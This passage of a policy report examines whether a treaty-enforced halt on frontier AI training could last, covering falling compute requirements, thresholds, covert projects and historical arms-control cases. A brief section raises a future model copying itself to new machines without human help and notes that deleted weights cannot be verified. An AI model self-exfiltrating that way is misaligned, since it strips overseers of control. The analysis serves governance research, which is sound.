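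*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had become 700 times faster by 2026, or about 2.5 times faster each year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5-fold | None | Reaching GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 |
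| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Benchmark scores, mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |
| Scher's best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Matching earlier models |

The fourth row comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, who also led the two papers above it. Three of the five estimates therefore share an author.

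The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks quickly become too easy. At one of Scher's score levels, estimated compute requirements fell 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute, though nobody had made a tenfold advance in that week. The slope stays very steep without Grok 3, which is another reason to distrust the estimate. The statistical method is also a problem, because Ho's 2024 model treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

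### Why catching up is faster

Scher measured how quickly later developers match an existing result, which is easier than achieving it first. Later developers know the result is possible and may have read how it was achieved. They can also train a smaller model on the earlier model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's performance for about 3% of the compute.

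Scher checks his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which takes more compute at inference and offsets some of the saving in training.

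Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's results depended on a few wasteful models. He withdrew the objection after Scher removed them and got similar numbers. He still thinks the method overstates the rate, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but he agrees that threefold is too low an estimate for catching up. Scher forecast that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, while Shah forecast about 13-fold.

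The distinction matters for a halt because distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but can't create ones that no model has. The fastest estimates therefore apply to a project copying what leading developers already have, while the slower ones are a better guide for a project trying to go further.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

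In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They took a small modern model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the changes they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 8. These included the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test raised the factor to 76, far short of the 22,000 that the 2024 paper had implied for 2012 to 2023.

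They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolating to typical 2023 training runs, they estimated a total reduction in computation of about 3,400-fold. Two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of this reduction on a logarithmic scale.

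If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from putting more computation into a few old ideas. A ban on larger runs would then slow progress by itself, as they suggest. But their evidence for this is thin. They extend their result to runs with about 100,000 times the computation of their largest LSTM runs, and Epoch AI calls a similar extrapolation in the paper heroic. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also about 80 times their figure for a typical 2023 run, so a project just below the limit would still get most of these gains.

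Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gain came from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily, generate with other models or aim at particular skills. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right but doubts that they account for the whole gain. Better data would also help a small project, and a data set, like a model, is a file that anyone can copy.

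### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a treaty caps training at 10²⁴. The requirement has to fall 500-fold before a project can reach the capability within the limit. If it falls by a factor of r each year, this takes

t = ln(500) ÷ ln(r) years.

If progress is 3-fold a year, t is 5.7 years, and at 60-fold it is 1.5 years. If restrictions on research cut progress to 1.5-fold, t is about 15 years. The table gives the same calculation for the draft's lower limit, below which nobody needs approval, and for a project that ignores the limits and runs 10,000 hidden H100e for a year.

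| Computation available to the project | Fall needed | At 1.5-fold a year | At 3-fold | At 10-fold | At 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP (10,000 hidden H100e) | 4-fold | 3.4 years | 1.3 years | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's ban) | 500-fold | 15 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²² FLOP (no approval needed) | 50,000-fold | 27 years | 9.8 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |

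The calculation assumes that compute requirements fall at a constant rate, that this rate is the same for large and small training runs, and that the project learns of every improvement as soon as anyone makes it. The last assumption is reasonable while researchers publish freely but would be too pessimistic if a treaty stopped them from publishing. Assuming a constant rate may also be too pessimistic, since a halt would take away much of the money and computing power behind recent progress. The calculation also assumes that the project trains from scratch, and it would need less compute if it had a copy of a strong model to build on.

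If compute requirements fell 3-fold a year, a treaty body would have to lower its limit to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP after 5.7 years to keep the same 500-fold margin. One H100 at 40% utilisation can perform that much computation in two months. Barnett writes that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

A single large improvement can also deliver several years of progress at once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which do more computation before answering, gained as much as ordinary models would from ten times more pre-training. At a 3-fold improvement per year, that is about two years of progress. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole in training thresholds, which don't count the extra computation because it takes place when somebody uses the model.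 Ansari notes that fine-tuning also typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³, the most the draft would allow.

### What it takes to invent a better method

If inventing better methods took thousands of chips, controls on chips would slow research even without separate rules. To test whether it takes that many, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Where the original paper for an innovation gave enough information, he estimated the total computation in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

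Many of the innovations needed very little compute. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 used eight chips, and one H100 could now repeat all their experiments in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett calculates that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. MIRI reads his results as showing that about two-thirds used less computing speed than 16 H100s, the draft's registration limit, and about two-thirds used less than 10²² FLOP. The draft's limits on chips would therefore have blocked only about a third of them.

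Inventing new methods takes more compute than these figures include. Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed ideas and most later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model. These tests are needed because, as one of the people who trained GPT-4.5 said, many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Barnett also left out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and everything developers do after pre-training.

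The computation used to develop each innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap would rule out many more of them. However, the researchers in his sample had plenty of chips. With fewer, they would probably have run smaller experiments and given up on poor ideas sooner. His conclusion that limits on compute alone would not dramatically slow research is sound for the past decade but less certain for the next. He draws the same conclusion about American export controls, since China already has enough chips for experiments of this size.

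### Restricting the research itself

Governments that wanted a long halt would therefore also need the draft's limits on research. How much time these limits would gain depends on how fast methods would improve without them. Suppose they cut progress to a third of its current rate, as MIRI guesses would happen if the 500 most important researchers stopped. If methods now improve 3-fold a year, they would then improve by the cube root of 3, or about 1.44-fold, a year, and the 500-fold fall would take 17 years. If methods now improve 60-fold a year, the top of the range, they would then improve 3.9-fold a year, which is still faster than the most widely cited estimate of progress without restrictions. The fall would then take four and a half years.

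Officials would also have to decide which work to restrict. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. If Millidge is right about data, that estimate may be too low, because much of the progress comes from people who filter text, write exercises and grade answers. Surge AI, which sells this kind of work to AI developers, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. The draft would allow a company to adapt an existing model for hospitals, which could involve much the same work.

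A government's own laboratories would be the hardest to check. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that a state might refuse to let inspectors into a classified research programme even if it was doing nothing forbidden, and that researchers could move to countries that refuse to track them. But he thinks a secret programme would have trouble recruiting leading researchers without anyone noticing their absence, which would help inspectors.

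Barnett also says that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for "more than a few months". In the table, only a project with a large hidden stock of chips could get around the fixed limit that quickly, and only if methods improve about 10-fold a year or faster. For a country that had accounted for nearly all its chips, the fixed limit alone would hold for one and a half to six years. That might be long enough to set up research restrictions, but not long enough to make them unnecessary.

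### AI systems as researchers

Watching a few hundred people is useful only while people, rather than AI systems, do the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems could keep speeding up AI progress with no increase in human researchers or training compute, which is close to the situation a halt would create. In their model, better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find and produce more capable AI systems that help find it. Progress accelerates by itself if these two effects together raise the pace of discovery by more than 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency. To illustrate, if the first effect added 0.5% and the second 0.3%, efficiency would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

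They estimate that acceleration would be self-sustaining only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents became available. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the effect has been getting stronger.

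Other evidence from 2026 also shows AI helping more. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. But these figures cover one software project, and writing code is only part of finding better training methods.

The 9% figure is mildly good news for a halt. The model implies that progress would slow over time if people and training compute were held fixed, which would make the later years in the table too pessimistic. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow it further. Even so, in February 2026 Epoch AI gave about a 15% chance that automated research would bring something like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. Such a gain would reduce the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example to 5 × 10²¹, an amount anyone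 could use without permission under the draft.

Well before that, a covert project could use AI systems to do part of the research and so recruit fewer of the scientists whose absence inspectors might notice.

### Running a copied model

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the terabyte or so of weights in the largest open models. Thirteen chips is below the draft's registration limit of 16. Ten thousand hidden H100e, MIRI's lowest guess, could hold about 770 copies of such a model, each working on its own tasks.

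If a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to control clusters of about a dozen chips. They could try to recognise dangerous use by how much computation it takes, but *Beyond Training* points out that this method would become less reliable as methods improve, just as a training threshold does.

Deleting the model would not be enough, because nobody could confirm that every copy was gone. Barnett, who calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, thinks even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run might not prove this, because someone with access to a chip may be able to work out the weights from physical traces such as its power use, and the developer has better access than any thief. Somebody could also have taken a copy before monitoring began.

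If the weights were public, thousands of people might have them. A future model might also be able to copy itself to new machines without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered extreme responses to this, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, but doubts that even those would be certain to work.

### How soon others follow the leaders

Any secret project could use the best open model available when a halt began, so it matters how far that model trails the leading ones. Estimates of the gap are rough. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months and with less training compute. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest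 Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that if China also stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would need perhaps two years.

A gap of months roughly matches the faster estimates of how quickly followers catch up. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would match it after about two years if methods improved 3-fold a year, nine months at 20-fold and seven months at 60-fold. But followers learn from the leaders' published work and train on their models' answers. A halt would leave them no new discoveries to learn from, but they could still largely train on the leaders' models, because the old models would remain in use.

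### When the leaders' advantage helps

The improvements that help a follower also help the leader, who has more chips to use them on. Sastry and colleagues add that a developer with more compute can test more ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues find that the largest developers gain most from new algorithms. The company with the largest cluster therefore tends to stay ahead, and the case for early warning depends on this.

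Suppose a covert project can use only 10²⁴ FLOP while lawful developers continue. If compute requirements fall 3-fold a year, the project would reach the capability in the example nearly six years after the lawful developers did. Those developers would have had that time to prepare defences and would by then have much stronger models.

The advantage matters less during a halt, because the lawful developers stop. They would keep their existing models and most of the world's chips, so a secret project that only matched those models would still face opponents who could run far more copies. If the project kept improving its models, it would then move ahead, possibly without anyone knowing.

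How soon a project could become dangerous depends on how much compute superintelligence would take with today's methods, which nobody knows. David Sacks put leading models near 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026, so a model trained with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example probably already exists. If superintelligence would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, a project limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would have to wait ten and a half years if the requirement fell 3-fold a year, or 28 years if it fell 1.5-fold a year. A project with 500,000 hidden H100e, MIRI's highest guess, could do 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and would have to wait about two and a half years at the 3-fold rate.

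## What enforced technology controls achieved in the past

Long before AI chips existed, governments tried to control dangerous technologies by bombing facilities, signing treaties and refusing to sell. Six cases have enough evidence to establish what the controls covered, how outsiders detected cheating, how much delay followed, and whether anyone redeveloped the technology.

### Iraq and the bombing of Osirak

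By 1969 Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check its declared sites. It began to consider building a bomb anyway. In 1975 France agreed to sell it a research reactor known as Osirak, though Iraq had asked for a different type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores in a French factory in 1979, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

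Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor gained very little time. Many American and Israeli officials have treated the raid as the model of a successful preventive strike, and Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, credited it with a delay of up to 15 years. The CIA's main estimate was that the reactor could have made 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, while Israel's estimate was 8 kilograms. Even a very compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken between seven and a half months and five years to make if nobody had interfered. But French technicians worked at the site every day, and Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to make enough plutonium for one bomb. They would also have used far more fuel than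 the research needed, and France could have stopped supplying it.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter says the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) also gives a figure of 7,000 scientists, adds 20,000 other workers, and puts the total value at $5 billion to $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the treaty so that IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was gone. Meanwhile, the Soviet KGB taught Iraqi officials how to disguise and disperse their new factories.

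Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Instead of making plutonium in a reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that bombs use.

Reiter reports that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. If so, the raid enlarged an existing programme rather than starting one. But the order is known from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose former co-author came to believe that he exaggerated. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, says that Iraqi scientists were studying enrichment before the raid, though Iraq declared that its leaders decided to pursue enrichment only afterwards. Iraq had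 been at war with Iran since 1980, which gave it another reason to want a bomb. The raid probably strengthened Iraq's commitment, but nobody can say how much of the 17-fold growth in scientific staff the raid caused.

The length of the delay is just as uncertain. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 and attributes this to the difficulty of enriching uranium. Reiter replies that Iraqi engineers had not finished designing the bomb, so plutonium from Osirak would not have given them a weapon by then either. But Davis and Kay estimate that one enrichment factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

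Outsiders discovered the scale of Iraq's nuclear programme only because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept UN inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire. For the previous ten years, IAEA inspectors had checked declared sites while a much larger secret programme grew elsewhere.

The new inspectors could search almost anywhere and dismantled what they found, but the expertise remained. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. It estimated that Iraq could make enough material for a bomb within five to seven years if sanctions and inspections both ended. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no evidence that Iraq had restarted the programme. Inspections and sanctions therefore seem to have halted the programme for longer than the bombing did, but only in a defeated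 country that could not refuse them.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner, and officials who have invested in the programme will want to. Her hypothesis rests on few examples, since she counts only three deliberate attacks of this kind. If it also holds for AI, attacks would delay a country that imports all its chips much longer than one that makes its own.

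### Iran before and after the strikes of June 2025

Iran's opponents have tried sabotage, negotiation and bombing. The Belfer Center brief mentions covert attacks on Iran's scientists and on the software that ran its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. These attacks may have delayed the programme somewhat, but it continued.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped the country's uranium enrichment at 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, and gave inspectors wide access. American officials estimated that under the agreement Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before it. The limits held for a little over three years. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% needed for weapons.

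In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but a second war began on 28 February 2026, and he again said the purpose was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear bomb.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) describes an IAEA report of 13 November 2026 on what inspectors no longer know about Iran's uranium. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day and estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. With further enrichment, that would supply about ten bombs, since the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, as roughly enough for one. Inspectors can't verify where this stock is or what condition it is in, and they have also lost track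 of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current inventory.

The only Iranian nuclear site inspectors had seen recently was the Bushehr power station, in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

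Bombing can destroy a country's centrifuges and still leave outsiders less able to judge how close it is to a weapon. Nobody can calculate from public information how long the bombing set back Iran's ability to make one, because the delay depends on uranium and equipment that inspectors have not seen. The IAEA's lack of information is not evidence that Iran is making a weapon, and Iran denies wanting one.

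The threat of further attacks also makes inspections harder to restore. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. When the US State Department offered $20 million for information about the programme, Iran objected that the reward could turn inspectors into spies. MIRI's draft treaty relies on inspections, informers and the threat of force, but in Iran each has made the others harder to use.

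### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but gave nobody the right to check compliance. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that a British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

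That programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight were reserve factories that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Some of the sites belonged to a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They got an inside account only in October 1989, nearly 18 years after the programme's expansion began, when the director of a major research institute defected to Britain. The programme's forty or more sites must have employed thousands of people. If each person had independently had even a 1% chance of reporting it, a leak would have been almost certain. The Soviet state evidently made the chance far smaller,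 which is a reason to be cautious about relying on informers to expose a secret AI project.

Discovery did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as 15 times. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their posts. Russia agreed that year to give access to its military laboratories, then drew out the negotiations until they ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so Leitenberg could not say whether the work had stopped.

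The convention worked better at the civilian sites. American and European governments paid to convert them, which gave visitors access and assured them that the staff had moved on to legitimate work.

There is no sign that the convention delayed the Soviet programme, but the programme progressed slowly. One of its aims was to use the new molecular genetics to make more dangerous organisms, yet in 1990 its stockpiles still contained only unmodified strains. Leitenberg does not say how much secrecy slowed the work, and the genetic work may simply have been difficult.

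### Computers sold to the Soviet bloc

From the late 1940s, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through an informal body called CoCom (*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, 1979). They controlled computers especially tightly. The Soviet Union had itself built working electronic computers by the early 1950s, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*.

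The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when each side first delivered similar machines. Soviet mainframes, the large computers that businesses and governments used, came seven to eight years after the IBM models they copied. The gap grew by about four years after allowing for quality, price and the number of machines produced. Soviet microprocessors lagged by four to six years and magnetic disks by about a decade. An American company delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

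The Soviet Union worked hard to get around the controls. In 1981 a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell gave the West documents on Soviet efforts to acquire foreign technology. Drawing on these documents, the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) reports that Soviet agencies fulfilled more than 3,500 requests for equipment and documents between 1976 and 1980. By the agencies' own count, about 70% of the items they acquired were subject to export controls. Richard Mueller, a West German smuggler, reportedly ran more than 75 front companies at one point. The National Academies panel had no doubt that many illegal shipments went undetected, but it found that most Soviet technology with both civilian and military uses was still five to ten years behind the West's and not catching up.

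The Soviet Union struggled to use even a complete factory bought from abroad. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a plant for making plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but it produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity, because the local metals were too poor. The National Academies panel concluded that copying an advanced chip depends more on a country's factories and skills than on having a sample to take apart. It made an exception for "keystone equipment", a few machines that make it possible to manufacture many other things. ASML's lithography machines fit that description.

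CoCom does not account for the whole lag. The CIA's list of causes includes central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas and poor customer support, but not export controls. *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis (Cappiello 2010), gives the controls more weight but says they worked together with a Soviet mistake. In 1967 the United States began to let Eastern European countries license simple computer production lines. Within months, the Soviet leadership moved money from its own designs to importing foreign technology. Cappiello argues that this made Soviet computing dependent on the West for new ideas.

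Her account partly supports Jensen Huang's claim that a country that can buy foreign technology has less reason to develop its own. It also suggests that the Soviet lag would have been shorter if the Soviet government had kept funding its own engineers, as China does now.

The Soviet bloc obtained Western software much more easily than Western hardware. The CIA believed that Soviet-bloc computers were running most of the system software IBM had released before 1978. An earlier CIA report found that IBM's technical documents, many of them openly available, had helped Soviet engineers more than IBM's machines had.

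The most worrying finding for a halt on AI is the CIA's judgment that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its highest-priority projects, and that the shortage affected ordinary industry and Soviet allies. Soviet weapons in service were often about as modern as Western ones, according to the National Academies. A secret AI project would likewise have first claim on whatever chips its government had. But it would need thousands of machines rather than the few those Soviet projects needed, so a shortage could still limit it.

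### Encryption

The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until 1996 it treated most encryption software as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators considered prosecuting him but dropped the case in 1996. By then his publisher had printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally take abroad and scan.

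Under U.S. export controls on encryption, American companies sold foreign customers weaker versions of their products. This kept strong encryption out of some everyday software for several years, until the government lifted most of the limits in 2000. But the controls did not stop anyone who specifically wanted strong encryption from getting it. A secret AI project could likewise get published training methods and model weights despite controls.

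### Inspections between the United States and Russia

Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons provide the fullest example of successful inspection. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited how many of these weapons the United States and Russia could deploy. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains that the two sides exchanged data about their forces, notified each other of changes, and used inspections to confirm the data. Each side could make 18 inspections a year.

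Both sides made full use of this right. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each made 18 inspections in 2011. By early 2018 they had made 252 in total, according to the Arms Control Association, or 18 a year for each side over seven years. They had also exchanged more than 14,700 notifications.

New START inspections could confirm how many warheads a missile carried without revealing their design. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their construction, but the number had to remain visible. Designers of AI verification want to check training runs in the same way, without exposing their design.

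New START inspectors also had a manageable number of places to visit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compares the treaty with START I, signed in 1991, which allowed 28 inspections a year across 70 sites. New START allowed 18 a year across 35 Russian sites, but ten of those inspections each did the work of two under START I, so the total was equivalent to 28. That doubled the rate from 0.4 to 0.8 inspections per site each year. MIRI's draft would allow 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. If a country had 2,000 buildings that might contain a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e, inspectors could visit 1% of them a year.

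Small-scale cheating would also have gained little. In February 2018 Russia declared 1,444 deployed warheads and the United States 1,350. Fifty hidden warheads would have added about 3% to Russia's total and would hardly have changed the balance between the two countries. Under a halt on AI training, however, neither side is supposed to have any forbidden projects, and a single hidden one could defeat the agreement's purpose.

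The arrangement lasted only while both governments wanted it. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022, months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, as Kyiv Independent's *Russia unilaterally halts US inspections of its nukes under New START treaty* reported. The United States could still use satellites, which NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists among the treaty's means of verification and which don't require the other side's permission. But satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a missile or what a data centre is computing.

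*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that AI inspectors would face many of the same difficulties as nuclear inspectors, including well-resourced cheats, sensitive information and equipment with both civilian and military uses. It warns that governments would probably accept less costly checks for AI because they considered it a lower priority, though this could change as the risks became more pressing. The incidents of 2026 have made governments pay more attention to AI, but none has yet offered to open its data centres to another on anything like New START's terms.

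### How chips compare with the other technologies

The six cases involve things that differ greatly in how easy they are to find and replace.

| | AI chips | Fissile material (for nuclear bombs) | Pathogens | Code and model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large clusters show up in satellite images and electricity records; small ones look like ordinary buildings | Reactors and large enrichment plants are hard to hide, but the finished material is compact | Laboratories can look like those that make vaccines | Almost none |
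| Civilian use | Very wide and growing | Mainly power stations, research and medicine | Medicine, agriculture and research | Very wide |
| Number of suppliers | A handful of companies | Few countries | Many laboratories, and nature | Anyone with a copy |
| Ease of copying | Very hard, even with years of state support | Hard; Iraq tried for about ten years without finishing | Easy to grow from a live sample, though harder to turn into a weapon | Immediate and almost free |

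Chips are most like fissile material in that they are hard to make and come from few suppliers, and most like pathogens in their civilian uses. Because of those uses, an undeclared data centre is weaker evidence of a violation than an undeclared enrichment plant. The data centre might belong to a bank, while few countries have an innocent reason to hide an enrichment plant.

Chips and enriched uranium also differ in two ways that affect how long controls can last. Enriched uranium keeps indefinitely, whereas chips wear out, which favours controls on chips. But physics limits how far designers can reduce the material a bomb needs, and the IAEA has used 25 kilograms as its yardstick for decades. The computation needed to match a given AI model, by published estimates, has been falling at least 2.5-fold a year. Inspectors can therefore safely tolerate fewer missing chips over time, while the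 amount of missing uranium they can tolerate stays about the same.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. That is a reason to base a treaty on chips, which inspectors can count, rather than on what models can do. A chip-based treaty does not help once a dangerous model exists, because the model's weights are in the table's last column.

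### Programmes that nobody discovered

Historians can study only the cheating that has been exposed. Iraq's programme came to light after a military defeat, and the Soviet programme after a director defected. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and the director had not defected, both programmes would have stayed hidden for longer, and inspections would have appeared more effective than they were.

Even exposed programmes are only partly known. Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme with Leitenberg, says that defectors and other former staff described only its nominally civilian part, while the larger and more important military part stayed secret. The National Defense University says that even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know about high-level decisions.

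The famous cases may be misleading because Iraq and the Soviet Union needed many years to build their weapons, which gave outsiders many chances to find out. An AI project that already had its chips might need only a year or two. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of exposure each year, it has a 15% chance of lasting 18 years, as the Soviet one did, but an 81% chance of lasting two. Even if detection were as good as it has ever been against nuclear programmes, an AI project could finish before it was exposed.

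The record of military strikes is also selective. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, surveys the cases in which governments bombed nuclear sites or considered doing so, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. According to the Belfer Center brief, attackers have chosen programmes at an early stage rather than countries about to get a bomb. If early programmes are easier to discourage, past strikes probably achieved more than an attack on an advanced programme would.

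Successful controls can also go unrecorded, because a government that considers cheating but decides inspectors would catch it may leave no documents about the decision. Some of the countries that never sought nuclear weapons may have made that choice. Counting only the known cheats therefore makes inspections look less effective than they are.

A failed search is also weak evidence that no secret programme exists. After the United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg found no sign that this influenced Soviet decisions. Soviet intelligence never found the secret programme because it did not exist, but an agency that failed to find a well-hidden programme would have had the same lack of evidence.

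## Whether governments would punish or attack a secret project

A government can know about a secret AI project and still do nothing. American officials visited Megaspeed seventeen months before they blacklisted it, and blacklisting a company is a mild step compared with bombing another country's data centre. Controls on chips work only if governments are willing to act on what inspectors find. To deter cheating, potential cheats must also believe that governments would act.

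### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

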